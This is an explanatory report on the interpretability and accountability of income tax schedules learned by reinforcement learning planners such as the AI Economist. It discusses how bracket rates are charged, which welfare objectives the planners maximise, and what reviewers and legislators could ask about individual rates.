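# Interpretability and Accountability of Tax Schedules Learned by Reinforcement Learning

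## Tax brackets, learned schedules and accountability

A tax schedule is a table that sets the share of income or profit a taxpayer owes. Legislatures normally settle the rates through debate and bargaining, and economists estimate their effects. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also trained computer programs to choose rates by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a score. The result, called a learned schedule, lists brackets and rates like any other tax table, and an official can read it in a minute. It can be much harder to find out why a rate is 35 percent rather than 25, or to find a person who will defend that choice.

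### Brackets and the two ways of charging them

A bracket is a range, such as incomes from 10,000 to 40,000, that carries its own rate. In most income taxes this is a marginal rate, which applies only to the slice of income inside the bracket. Take someone who earns 50,000 under a made-up schedule:

| Bracket | Marginal rate | Income inside the bracket | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
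| 10,000 to 40,000 | 20% | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| Above 40,000 | 40% | 10,000 | 4,000 |

The bill is 11,000, or 22 percent of the income, even though people would say that this person is "in the 40 percent bracket". Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, trained a program to set income tax rates under the same rule. In slightly simplified notation it reads

T(z) = Σⱼ τⱼ × max(0, min(z, bⱼ₊₁) − bⱼ)

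where z is the income, bracket j runs from bⱼ to bⱼ₊₁, and τⱼ is its rate.

A whole-base rate applies to the taxpayer's entire tax base once it falls into the bracket. If the rates in the table above were whole-base rates, a firm with a profit of 50,000 would owe 40 percent of all of it, or 20,000. Tax would also jump at the bracket boundary. A firm would pay 20 percent, or 8,000, on a profit of 40,000, but 16,000.40 on a profit of 40,001, so one extra unit of profit would add a little over 8,000 in tax. Under marginal rates, it would add 0.40.

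The two printed tables would look identical, so a reviewer has to find the charging rule in the surrounding text before calculating the tax. The rule matters a good deal for the fairness tax, which researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, had a program learn. It is a whole-base tax on profit, and its brackets are ranges of a score for how equally a firm serves different groups of consumers.

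### How a program learns a schedule

Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?*, an early plain-language account, explains reinforcement learning with the video game Pong. The program starts by moving its paddle more or less at random. It gets a reward each time it returns the ball, and training makes the moves that led to a reward more likely in similar positions. After enough games, it returns every volley.

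In the tax version, choosing a set of rates takes the place of moving the paddle. The program that chooses them is the planner (economists say "social planner"), and it works inside a simulated economy. The economy that Zheng and colleagues built has four or ten simulated workers who gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. A run lasts ten tax years, and each year goes roughly like this:

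1. The planner picks a marginal rate for each of seven brackets, in steps of five percentage points from 0 to 100. The researchers fixed the bracket boundaries beforehand.
2. The workers gather, trade and build.
3. The simulation collects the tax and pays the revenue back to the workers in equal shares.
4. The planner receives a score, which goes up or down with a measure of social welfare that the researchers chose.

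Over many runs, training makes the planner more likely to repeat choices that preceded higher scores. Seven brackets with 21 possible rates each give about 1.8 billion possible tables, which is one reason to have a program do the search.

The workers also learn, each from its own reward, which rises with coins and falls with effort. A worker who meets a higher rate may therefore work less or trade differently. Because the planner and the workers keep adapting to each other, training can easily go wrong. For example, workers who meet heavy taxes too early may learn that work is never worth the effort and stop. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues first trained the workers for a long period under highly random taxes, so that they learned to cope with many schedules. The planner began to optimise in earnest only after about 30 million steps.

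If the planner has tried both 30 and 35 percent many times in a middle bracket, and the score tended to be higher after 35, training shifts the planner towards 35. That is how the rate gets into the table, and no step of the process produces a reason for it. The planner also sets all seven rates together and receives a single score, so the score alone does not show which rate raised it.

### Reading the rates, knowing the reasons, having someone to ask

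An official who says they need to understand a tax schedule could want several different things. They may want to know the tax on a given income, which they can work out with a pencil and the table of rates.

The official may want to know why the rate is 35 percent and why the next bracket up has a lower rate. The table doesn't include the reasons, and the people who trained the planner may have little to add. Zheng and colleagues wrote the simulation and chose the score themselves, but concluded that they could not give an intuitive explanation of their learned schedules because the simulated economies were too complex.

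The official may instead want someone to answer for the rates, meaning a named person or office that will appear before a committee, take questions, and face consequences if the answers are bad. This depends more on institutions than on computing. It doesn't require an economic reason for the rates, since a minister can answer for a rate that was set in a coalition bargain without one. Even if an economist can fully explain a rate, there may be no office that has taken responsibility for it.

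### What "interpretable" means

Machine learning researchers would use the word "interpretability" for both reading the rates and understanding the reasons for them, and they have argued about the word for at least a decade. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), an essay by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, divided the subject into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else can be learned from it. The essay considered transparency at the level of the whole model, its parts, and its training algorithm.

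*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines these levels briefly, though it calls the concept "ill-defined". A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and work out its output for a given input. It is decomposable if a person can analyse each component independently. It is algorithmically transparent if a person can examine the mathematical route from input to output. This last definition differs slightly from Lipton's, which referred to the training algorithm.

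A tax table easily passes the test of simulatability, as the calculation above for an income of 50,000 showed. It also looks decomposable, since each line has one rate, although in an economy where people trade with each other a rate can affect people outside its own bracket. The planner that produced the table, however, is a neural network, and nobody can hold one in their head and calculate what it will do. When someone describes a learned schedule as interpretable, it is therefore worth asking whether they mean the table or the planner.

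Researchers also disagree about whether interpretability belongs to the model alone or depends on who is looking. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats it as mainly a feature of a model's form, whatever the values of its parameters, and treats knowledge of the subject matter as irrelevant. It does add practical conditions, such as whether the developers have released the code and described the training. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) requires a model to be interpretable *for* a particular target, but leaves the formal conditions for this as an open question.

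For tax schedules, the useful sense of interpretability is how far a given person can understand what a schedule does and why its rates are what they are. Its interpretability may therefore differ between a tax lawyer and a shopkeeper. If only form counted, an official could replace every rate with a random number and the schedule would be just as interpretable as before. That may be a sensible convention for physicists comparing types of model, but it is of little help to a legislator, who is asking about the rates themselves.

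The field does not look close to agreeing on a definition of interpretability. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) says that the field has failed to settle on one, and offers its own. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some writers distinguish interpretability from "explainability" while others use the words interchangeably. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 people from industry and academia treated them as interchangeable. That is a tiny sample, but it is a good reason for an official to ask a supplier who promises an "interpretable" or "explainable" schedule exactly what the supplier will be able to explain, and to whom.

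### What accountability requires

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens follows other scholars in tracing it to 1085, when William I required England's landholders to render a count of what they possessed, partly for tax. Authorities now owe the public an account, a reversal of the original relationship.

Bovens, a scholar of public administration, complains that "accountability" has become a dustbin for good intentions, and defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor (an official or an organisation) has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum (such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist) can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be formal penalties, and can include a forced resignation, humiliation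 on television or a parliament's veto. Consequences only have to be possible, but without that possibility the actor is merely providing information.

In practice, the accountability relationship proceeds from informing to debating to judging. A more recent introduction to the field, *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, describes the first step as a "reason-giving requirement", which a learned schedule is likely to have trouble meeting. A ministry can give the forum the table, the code and the training records, but these don't amount to much of an account if nobody can give a reason for the 35 percent rate.

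Neither transparency nor consultation meets Bovens's definition of accountability, though people often mistake them for it. Publishing the code gives a forum material to work with, but it does not oblige anyone to appear before that forum. Asking taxpayers what they think of a draft schedule lets them influence it, whereas accountability mostly comes afterwards, when somebody must justify what they did. Bovens admits that the line blurs, because a parliament can make a minister defend a position in advance. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* also separates accountability as a virtue, a term of praise for officials who behave well, from accountability as a mechanism. People who call an AI system "accountable" are usually praising it without showing that the mechanism exists.

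The actor for a learned schedule has to be a person or group of people, because the planner has no conduct to justify and nothing to lose. Many people are involved, including the minister who brings the bill, the analysts who chose the score, the contractors who built the simulated economy, and the legislators who voted. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Parliamentary systems usually solve it by making the minister answer for everyone below, and the same arrangement could work here if those people prepare the minister to explain their choices. When asked why a rate is 35 percent, the minister can reply that the program scored it highest. A competent committee will then ask why the ministry chose that score and why anyone should expect real taxpayers to behave like the simulated ones, which are choices that people made and can be asked to defend.

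### Who builds planners, and who uses them, in 2026

Universities and research laboratories develop most planners. Brookings notes that the idea of using reinforcement learning to set policy in a simulated economy goes back at least to 2004. The best-known version is by Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce and Harvard. Later work has reused their wood-and-stone economy. For example, *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) trains a different planner in it.

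Another line of work uses TaxAI, a simulator that handles ten thousand households and is calibrated with US data, according to Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026). *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) adds a basic income that the program learns together with the taxes. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) has several simulated governments compete for capital while each learns its own taxes. In both studies the program adjusts the parameters of a smooth tax curve, so there is no table of brackets to give anyone. Zheng and colleagues chose to use brackets so that they could compare their results with real-world policies.

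The most recent paper, *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, November 2026), uses large language models instead of a reinforcement learning planner. The models test candidate tax policies in a simulated economy before choosing one. Simulated GDP for 2025 was 8.89 percent higher than when the models decided directly, and 10.29 percent higher when the simulation included an epidemic. Mi and colleagues call their system only a starting point. Zheng and colleagues similarly wrote in 2022 that their results were "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy", and Rawat (2026) judges that earlier work "suggestive rather than decisive".

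Governments use computer models to evaluate tax proposals that someone is already responsible for, whereas a reinforcement learning planner produces the proposal itself. The standard government tool is microsimulation. As Brookings describes it, a person proposes the rates, and the model calculates what each taxpayer in a large file of anonymised returns would owe, with some allowance for changes in behaviour that economists have estimated from past data.

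Tax offices have also taken up AI, but headlines about "AI tax reform" can mislead, because the four accounts below describe administration and enforcement, and none describes a program setting a rate. Khalisha's *Government turns to AI to track wealthy taxpayers and their assets* (2026) reports that Indonesia's tax office is developing a dashboard to track the assets of wealthy people. Mondal's *Tax department turns to AI for sharper scrutiny, compliance* (2026) reports that India's tax department combines several government databases to look for anomalies. China Daily's *China taps AI for tax system modernization drive* (2026) describes measures for processing taxes and fees. Pakistan Today's *Pakistan AI tax reforms in execution, FBR sees gains* (2026) describes "AI-driven tax reforms" that widen the tax base and have flagged 840 high-risk audits.

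A news search and a web search in late 2026 found no government that has enacted a learned schedule, but two searches are weak evidence that none has. A city or province could have adopted one without much coverage, and a finance ministry could have used a planner while drafting a schedule without disclosing it.

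## Find out what the schedule is and what it maximises

Before judging any rate in a learned schedule, a reviewer should find out whether the printed rates or the program that produced them would become law. The reviewer also needs to know what score the developers trained the program to maximise, because a different score can produce different rates for the same economy. Neither answer is in the table of rates, but both are usually in a technical paper or its appendix.

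### A table, a rule or a program

A fixed table keeps the same rates until someone changes the law. Zheng and colleagues used a fixed version of the US federal income tax as a comparison in their simulated economy. Its seven marginal rates, rising from 10 to 37 percent, stayed the same through all ten tax years. A learned table could also be fixed if developers trained the planner, copied out one set of rates and then switched the planner off.

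A rule turns current data into rates. The best-known example in tax economics is a formula that Emmanuel Saez published in 2001, which Zheng and colleagues also ran as a comparison:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) × e)

In this formula, τ(z) is the marginal rate at income z. G(z) measures how much weight the government gives to people who earn more than z, so it is low when the government aims to help the poor. a(z) describes the shape of the income distribution around z. The elasticity of income, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of each extra coin rises by 1 percent.

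Rates under this rule change when incomes change, but anyone with the data can recalculate them. With made-up values of 0.4 for G and 1.5 for a, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of about 31 percent, and an elasticity of 3 gives about 12 percent. In the study, a standard regression on the simulated incomes produced the elasticity of 0.87, but social welfare was highest when the researchers assumed a value of about 3. A written rule therefore still requires judgement, but a critic can see where that judgement was used.

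Reinforcement learning can also produce a rule that people can read. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) trained a planner to set federal subsidies in a simulated pandemic, while simulated US states learned how strictly to restrict activity. They allowed only log-linear rules, in which each input has a visible weight, so a reader can see that the successful rules responded strongly to changes in recovery and vaccination rates. Readable rules have worked less well for income tax so far. In their first paper, from 2020, Zheng and colleagues tried linear rules in the wood-and-stone economy and found that they did significantly worse than the other taxes tested.

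A program can also keep learning while it is in use. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a large language model acts as the planner in a simulation with up to a hundred workers. At the start of each tax year, the model receives a record of earlier rates and the welfare that followed, and can change each of seven rates by up to 20 percentage points. It learns through this record, so it can keep learning for as long as the system runs, although it has instructions to experiment first and settle later.

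A legislature that votes for a tax table approves the numbers in it. If it votes for a rule, it approves a way of calculating the numbers, and the office that supplies the data becomes more important. If it votes for a program that keeps learning, it approves little beyond the objective and any limits on the program, because both the rates and the way of choosing them can change afterwards.

### What the AI Economist's planner does each year

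The AI Economist's planner is a neural network that can set a new rate for each bracket every tax year or leave the rate unchanged. The papers show one rate per bracket, which can make the schedule look like a fixed table. With 1.8 billion possible tables each year, more than 10⁹² different sequences are possible over ten years.

Before choosing, according to Zheng and colleagues, the planner receives the following data:

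- the coins, wood and stone that each worker owns
- market prices, open offers and past trades
- the tax rates in force
- each worker's income and marginal rate in the previous year, worker by worker

The planner does not receive the workers' skill, which determines how many coins each one earns for a house. The researchers describe the tax as anonymous because all workers face the same table. In an economy of four, though, this anonymity is weak. When the researchers studied the effects of the second-highest bracket, only the most skilled worker had income in it, so its rate was in effect a rate for one person, and the planner had that person's income from the year before. A national tax would rarely have this problem, but a small jurisdiction with two or three very rich residents might.

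The network also keeps a memory of earlier years in the run, so two years with identical data can have different rates. Rates can differ even when both the data and the history are the same, because the network outputs a probability for each option and the simulation then draws one at random. If the network gives a 60 percent chance to a rate of 30 percent and a 40 percent chance to a rate of 50 percent, taxpayers in the same position would face 30 percent in some runs and 50 percent in others. A ministry could remove this randomness by always taking the most probable option, but that would be a different policy from the one the researchers evaluated.

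Other planners work from much less information. In the *TaxAI* simulator (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the government receives seven numbers: the wage rate, plus the average wealth, income and productivity of the richest 10 percent and the poorest 50 percent of households. It uses these to reset its tax and spending parameters. The network that turns the numbers into parameters may be just as opaque, but an auditor could at least list all its inputs.

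The AI Economist's network changed during training, which ran for 50 million steps without taxes and then for another billion with them. Early in the second stage, the researchers capped the tax rates, starting at 10 percent according to their 2021 preprint, and gradually raised the cap to 100 percent. After training, the network's settings can stay fixed while its rates still change from year to year. An official therefore has to ask separately whether the rates can change after adoption and whether the network can.

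### The published table is an average

The rates that Zheng and colleagues show for the four-worker economy are averages over ten planners, each trained separately from a different random starting point. They averaged the rate in each bracket over the last 40 runs for each planner, a total of 400 runs and 4,000 tax years. The averages cover many different conditions, and a planner may never have set all seven of those rates in the same year.

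In the example with 30 and 50 percent, the average would be 38 percent. The planner could not have set that rate, because its rates go in steps of five percentage points.

An average can still be a fair summary if the rates vary little. The 2022 paper reports standard deviations with its averages, but the 2020 paper does not report the variation. Planners trained separately in the same setting also ended up with similar schedules. The median distance between two of these schedules was 0.15, compared with 0.57 for planners from different settings. If this is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of seven rates written as fractions, 0.15 amounts to a gap of about 6 percentage points in every bracket, or 15 points in a single bracket. That is close by the standards of machine learning, but a difference of 6 points in every bracket would matter to a finance minister.

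Averaging also hides how people respond to changes in tax rates. A flat tax of 20 percent one year and 60 percent the next averages 40 percent. Someone who earns 100 coins each year pays 80 over the two years, the same as under a constant 40 percent tax. Someone who can shift 50 coins of income into the 20 percent year pays 60. High earners in the simulation learned to move income between years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets. A ministry that enacted the average table should therefore not assume it would achieve the same revenue or equality as the planner.

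The distinction matters for the best-known evidence about the system, the 2020 paper's experiment with human participants. People recruited online played a simplified version of the game, without trading, in groups of four for real money. Zheng and colleagues chose one fixed set of rates, which they called "Camelback" for its shape, instead of using the live planner. The rates came from a planner trained with little randomness, because more random planners had transferred less well to the new setting. They also divided the bracket boundaries by three, since people earned less than the simulated workers.

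Camelback did about as well as the Saez rates on equality times productivity, and better than all the alternatives on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players. This is encouraging, but it covers only one hand-picked table of rates in a five-minute game. The same paper's main result, a 16 percent gain over Saez, comes from simulated workers and a planner that reset its rates every year. Zheng and colleagues left it to future research to work out how to test a changing tax on people.

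### Two formulas for a good economy

Zheng and colleagues trained planners on two different objectives. The one they are best known for multiplies equality by productivity, or total output:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Cᵢ − Cⱼ| / (2N × Σᵢ Cᵢ)

Equality = 1 − Gini × N / (N − 1)

Score = equality × Σᵢ Cᵢ

Cᵢ is the number of coins that worker i holds after taxes and payments, and N is the number of workers. The Gini index adds up the differences in coins between every pair of workers and scales the total by the size of the economy. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. Later researchers have kept the formula, and *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* measures social welfare with the same product.

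The other objective is a weighted sum of utility, which stands for how well off each worker is:

uᵢ = (Cᵢ^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − Lᵢ

Score = Σᵢ ωᵢ × uᵢ, with ωᵢ proportional to 1/Cᵢ

Lᵢ is the worker's effort so far. The constant η, which is 0.23 in the preprint's settings, makes each extra coin worth a little less than the one before. The weights ωᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for workers with fewer coins. Effort counts against this score but is not included in the product of equality and output, so a planner that maximises the product gains nothing by sparing people work.

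### The judgement inside the product

Multiplying equality by output sounds like a neutral way to balance them. Consider two small economies, each with four workers:

- Economy A: the workers hold 50, 150, 300 and 500 coins. Output is 1,000 and equality is 0.5.
- Economy B: the workers hold 80, 140, 230 and 350 coins. Output is 800 and equality is 0.625.

In a move from A to B, the poorest worker gains 30 coins and the other three lose 230 between them, with the second-poorest among those who lose. People would be divided over whether to accept that trade, but A and B both score 500, so the planner's objective favours neither.

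A little algebra makes the judgement easier to see. With four workers in order from poorest to richest, equality times output is the same as

2 × C₁ + 4/3 × C₂ + 2/3 × C₃ + 0 × C₄

An extra coin for the poorest of the four workers adds 2 points to the score, while an extra coin for the richest adds nothing, because the fall in equality cancels the gain in output. The richest worker's income can raise the score only through its effect on the other three, for example when the tax passes some of it on to them. With N workers, the one in position k from the bottom has a weight of 2(N − k)/(N − 1), so the weight is always 2 for the poorest and 0 for the richest. A legislator might agree with those weights but would be unlikely to guess them from the phrase "equality times productivity".

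The researchers could have combined the same two measures differently. If they had squared equality before multiplying, B would have scored higher, by 312.5 to 250. With the square root of equality, A would have scored higher, by about 707 to 632.

The choice between families of objectives matters at least as much. The 2020 paper lists several possible weights for utility, and the table below applies them to the same two economies, leaving effort out:

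| Objective | Economy A | Economy B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality × output | 500 | 500 | Tie |
| Utility, weighted by 1/coins | 48.7 | 58.3 | B |
| Utility, equal weights | 343 | 295 | A |
| Utility of the poorest worker only | 25.1 | 36.6 | B |

Scores are comparable only within a row. If people in B earn less because they work less, counting effort would help B in the second and third rows.

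The ranking of actual candidate schedules in the simulation also depended on the objective. Zheng and colleagues found that the Saez tax always scored higher than the US federal rates on weighted utility, but often scored lower on equality times output, particularly with ten workers. The learned planner produced similar schedules for the two objectives when there were four workers, but different ones when there were ten. Rawat likewise notes that the welfare ranking depends on the welfare function and on the assumption that people respond only in ways the simulation allows.

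With four workers, the planner's reported gains over the Saez tax were more than 12 percent on equality times output and more than 8 percent on weighted utility. With ten workers, they were 8.6 and 2 percent. A 12 percent gain in equality times output could come from more equality, more output, or a gain in one that outweighed a loss in the other, so it does not mean that people were 12 percent richer. A reviewer should ask for the equality and output figures separately.

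### Choices outside the formula

The welfare formula only partly determines what training rewards. The planner's reward at each step is the change in welfare since the previous step, multiplied by a discount factor that shrinks by 0.998 with each step. A run lasts 1,000 steps, so a gain at the end counts for only about 13.5 percent as much as the same gain at the start. Zheng and colleagues explain that they picked 0.998 for its practical benefits in training and did not tune it further. That is reasonable for a simulation, but it would be an odd basis for a country's tax law, since governments argue at length about how much weight to give to the future.

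The training objective also includes a bonus for randomness in the planner's choices, to keep it trying different rates. In the preprint, this bonus has a weight of 0.125. The bonus made learning more stable, but it also meant that the planner was rewarded for randomness as well as welfare.

The word "utilitarian" can also mislead. In the 2020 paper it describes a sum in which every worker's utility has the same weight, but in the 2022 paper it describes an objective that gives poorer workers more weight. As the table shows, a different economy scores better under each objective. The 2022 paper also describes the weights in two ways, once as the inverse of income before tax and once, in the formula, as the inverse of the coins a worker holds. The public code, Salesforce's *Foundation + AI Economist*, would be the natural place to check which was used. Salesforce archived it in November 2023,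 so a reviewer can still read it but is unlikely to find anyone maintaining it.

### What optimisation does to politics

Even a clear objective may not satisfy everyone. Mökander and Schroeder (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* that the hardest problems would remain even if the system worked exactly as intended. They imagine a country that broadly agrees on reducing economic inequality and lets a reinforcement learning system find the taxes to do it. Policymakers choose the goal, the levers (such as rates, exemptions and credits) and the data. The system then tries taxes on the actual population, records how people respond and keeps adjusting.

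This is the purest form of a continually revised schedule, and Mökander and Schroeder do not recommend building it. It would need all financial transactions to be digital and linked to a central national system, which even Sweden does not have. They distinguish it from the AI Economist, which experiments only on simulated workers.

Their argument draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who described how modern states replace tradition with calculable rules and efficient means to given ends. One objection is that optimising for a chosen end shuts out competing values, such as individual freedom. Such a system gives no weight to anything outside its goal and explicit limits. That describes training accurately, and one small example is that the product does not count effort.

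The formula that a schedule maximises can include more than one value. Mökander and Schroeder expect a real goal to combine several measures. Mi, Zhang and colleagues let the government in their simulator pursue growth, equality, welfare or a mixture, and Trott and colleagues trained their pandemic rules under a wide range of weights on health and the economy. But a formula needs a number for how much of one value is worth how much of another, even though legislators who disagree about freedom and equality can vote for the same tax table for different reasons.

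If the planner produces a fixed table, parliament can reject it for any reason, including one that the formula leaves out. Parliament has no such opportunity when a system revises the tax by itself. The objection is therefore strong against the system that Mökander and Schroeder imagine, but much weaker against a table that goes to a vote.

Karten and colleagues tried one possible remedy in simulation. At the end of each year, the workers read platforms from the planner and a challenger, and could vote to keep the planner or replace it. Welfare improved, but the voters were language models with invented biographies, so the result doesn't show whether real citizens would feel that such a vote gave them enough say.

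Mökander and Schroeder also argue, from Kantian moral philosophy, that an optimised tax overrides citizens' sense of what they owe each other. People can regard tax as a contribution to their society, whereas a system that learns how to extract the most from each group treats them as a means to a target. Mökander and Schroeder have no measurements of how a learned tax affects anyone's sense of duty, and they concede that the tax would touch only one part of people's lives. The Saez formula also models taxpayers as people who respond to incentives, so a learned table is no worse than existing economics on that point, but continually experimenting on the population goes further.

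Steinmo and D'Attoma, who studied willingness to pay taxes in countries including Sweden and the United States, found that people trust institutions and obey laws more where the rules are clear, coherent and consistently applied. A fixed learned table could meet that standard more easily than a tax whose rates keep changing as the program learns.

The third objection concerns self-determination. People are supposed to choose the ends and use science to find the means, but a system that shapes what citizens want would end up choosing the ends too. The AI Economist provides no evidence either way, because its workers all have the same fixed utility formula and only their behaviour adapts. Ordinary taxes also change behaviour, often on purpose, so the objection depends on the stronger claim that a learning system would change people's preferences, which is still a conjecture. It becomes more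 plausible if the program receives data on citizens' attitudes, as the imagined system would, and scores better when those attitudes shift. A government could make it less plausible by withholding such data and putting every change of rates to a vote.

Mökander and Schroeder see one clear benefit to set against these objections. A program cannot maximise "fairness" until somebody has written down what it means, so aims that politicians might prefer to leave vague become explicit, and the public can argue about them. The AI Economist partly supports this. Anyone can look up its formula and work out that an extra coin for the richest worker adds nothing to the total being maximised. Few people will do that work, though, and Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and hide behind the AI system's results.

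A legislator who doesn't want to do the algebra can ask the ministry for a dozen pairs of small economies like A and B, choose the better one in each pair, and only then look at the scores. If the rejected economy repeatedly has the higher score, the planner has been maximising something the legislator does not want, however well it has done so.

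## Explain why each rate has its value

A legislator who accepts the planner's objective can still ask why it leads to 35 percent in one bracket and 20 percent in the next. Tax economists can answer that question for rates derived from a formula, and their answer is a good standard for learned rates. The AI Economist's rates fall well short of that standard, though there are several ways to explain them better.

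### What an explanation looks like in tax theory

Saez's formula, rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e), where e is the elasticity of income, comes from a thought experiment. A government raises the rate in one narrow band of income by just enough to collect one extra coin, assuming that nobody changes their behaviour, and shares the money equally among everyone. Three things happen:

1. The population as a whole receives one coin.
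2. The people with incomes above the band pay that coin. G is the value of a coin in their hands compared with a coin shared among everyone, so if G is 0.4, their loss counts as 0.4 coins.
3. Some people inside the band earn less, because they now keep less of each coin. The government loses the tax it used to collect on those earnings, which comes to a × e × rate / (1 − rate).

The term a compares the income at stake inside the band with the number of people above it, so it is large when many people might respond and few would pay. In the top bracket, a is the average income divided by the difference between that average and the threshold. For example, if the average is three times the threshold, a is 1.5.

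The best rate is the one at which the lost tax exactly uses up the gain from the first two effects. With the same made-up values as before, 0.4 for G and 1.5 for a, it is about 31 percent if e is 0.87 and about 12 percent if e is 3. The table shows the net gain, in coins, from collecting one more coin at different starting rates:

| Current rate | Net gain if e = 0.87 | Net gain if e = 3 |
|---|---|---|
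| 10% | +0.46 | +0.10 |
| 20% | +0.27 | −0.53 |
| 30% | +0.04 | −1.33 |
| 40% | −0.27 | −2.40 |

If asked why the rate is 31 percent and not 20, the ministry can reply that at 20 percent a further increase would still do more good than harm. Opponents can then identify the assumption they dispute. Someone who thinks people respond much more strongly to tax will want 12 percent, and the two sides can debate the evidence. Someone who thinks a rich person's coin should count for more than 0.4 can dispute that value instead.

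The formula has two weaknesses. G and a depend on people's incomes, which depend on the tax, so a new rate changes the numbers used to justify it. Karten and colleagues, who give the full derivation, note that the formula also relies on the key assumption that changing a rate affects only the incomes inside its own band. This is often false in an economy where people trade with each other.

### What the planner learned with four workers

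In the four-worker economy, Zheng and colleagues report that the AI Economist's planner, on average, set the highest marginal rates on incomes from 39 to 160 coins and the lowest on the brackets on either side, from 9 to 39 coins and from 160 to 510. By contrast, the US federal rates in the comparison rise with income, and the Saez rates in this economy fall.

The schedule's gains of 8 and 12 percent over the Saez tax are more impressive because the researchers had already searched for the elasticity that made the Saez tax perform best. Under this schedule, the most skilled worker transferred 46 percent more to the rest than under the other taxes, and the least skilled workers earned 9 percent more from trading. The top bracket contained 92 percent fewer incomes, and the bracket below it contained at least 64 percent more.

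None of this explains why the bracket from 39 to 84 coins has a high rate and the one just below it has a low rate. A tax economist could easily suggest a reason for part of the pattern. A high rate on the slice from 39 to 160 coins also collects money from everyone who earns more than 160, without reducing what they keep of their next coin. If that slice's rate goes up by ten points, someone who earns 300 coins pays 12.1 coins more. A low rate from 160 to 510 then gives them a good reason to keep building.

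That explanation sounds sensible and may be right, but a high rate from 9 to 39 coins would collect money from even more people, and the planner set a low rate there. The economist could account for this, perhaps by saying that low earners are easily discouraged, but could probably have explained the opposite pattern equally well. Trott and colleagues warn against such over-interpretation because a plausible explanation of a complex model may not hold up in new situations.

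Zheng and colleagues consider an intuitive explanation of the rates impossible and do not offer one. Different economies produced different schedules, which they take as evidence that the method adapts well, but a sceptical committee could take this as evidence that the rates depend on details of an invented map.

The planner's rates have an explanation in one setting, a much simpler economy that the researchers also built. In it, 100 workers each choose once how much to work, and one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else's. Saez's assumptions hold there, and the planner learned nearly the same rates as his formula gives. This is good evidence that the training works, but it doesn't explain the rates in the wood-and-stone economy, where no formula gives the right answer.

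### How a tax on the rich reaches the poor

Zheng and colleagues worked out one part of the economics. When the tax rate on incomes from 204 to 510 coins rises, the two least skilled workers earn less, even though their incomes are below that bracket.

A higher tax on the most skilled worker also lowers the incomes of less skilled workers. Building a house takes one unit of wood and one of stone, and earns the builder between 10 and 30 coins depending on skill. Skilled workers therefore buy materials and build, while the less skilled gather materials and sell them. When the most skilled worker buys less because of the tax, the price of materials and the number of trades fall.

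Suppose a builder earns 30 coins for a house and pays two gatherers 5 coins each, leaving 20 coins of taxable income. The builder won't do the work for less than 12 coins. At a tax rate of 20 percent, the builder keeps 16 coins, so the house is worth building. At 50 percent, the builder would keep only 10, so they stop building, and each gatherer loses 5 coins although their own tax rate hasn't changed.

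Saez's formula includes the tax that the government no longer collects from the builder but leaves out the builder's own lost income. For small tax changes this is reasonable, because people who choose to work slightly less were close to indifferent about that last bit of work. The formula also leaves out the gatherers' loss, but the same reasoning does not apply to them, because they did not choose to sell less and would happily have continued.

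This may help explain why the Saez tax worked best with an elasticity of about 3 when the regression had found 0.87. For the regression, the researchers imposed flat taxes at many rates, recorded total income under each, and fitted a line. Workers who keep 10 percent less of each coin earn about 9 percent less if the elasticity is 0.87 and 27 percent less if it is 3. The researchers name interactions between workers as a key factor in the mismatch. If they are right, the value of 3 largely corrects for effects that the formula omits.

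Officials should therefore be careful with formulas too. A ministry that used an elasticity of 3 could publish a clear derivation of its 12 percent rate, but that elasticity would poorly describe how taxpayers behave. The ministry's only real defence of it would be that it worked best in the simulation, which is also the defence of a learned rate.

### Change one thing and run the simulation again

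The most direct way to find out why a rate is 35 percent is to try 30 and 40 percent instead. An analyst keeps the other six rates fixed, changes this one, lets the simulated workers adapt, and records equality, output and each worker's income. With seven brackets and 21 possible rates, there are only 140 ways to change a single rate in the planner's table. Testing them all takes little computation compared with a billion steps of training. The ministry could then say, for example, that a rate of 45 percent lowers the score by 3 percent, mainly because the builder buys less stone.

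The workers need enough time to adapt. Karten and colleagues varied the length of the tax year in their simulation and found that the planner reached 62 percent of the best achievable welfare when a year lasted 8 steps and 90 percent when it lasted 128. In the short years, workers were still adjusting to one set of rates when the next took effect. An analyst who stops a rerun too early would also be observing workers who haven't finished adjusting.

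Sometimes a rerun shows that a rate has no good reason behind it. Karten and colleagues searched among variations on their own planner's seven-bracket schedule and found one, with a higher rate on incomes from $192,000 to $244,000, that raised welfare by a further 10 percent. The original rate on those incomes was therefore not the best available, even by the planner's own objective. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning in general can settle on a poor solution without any sign of it.

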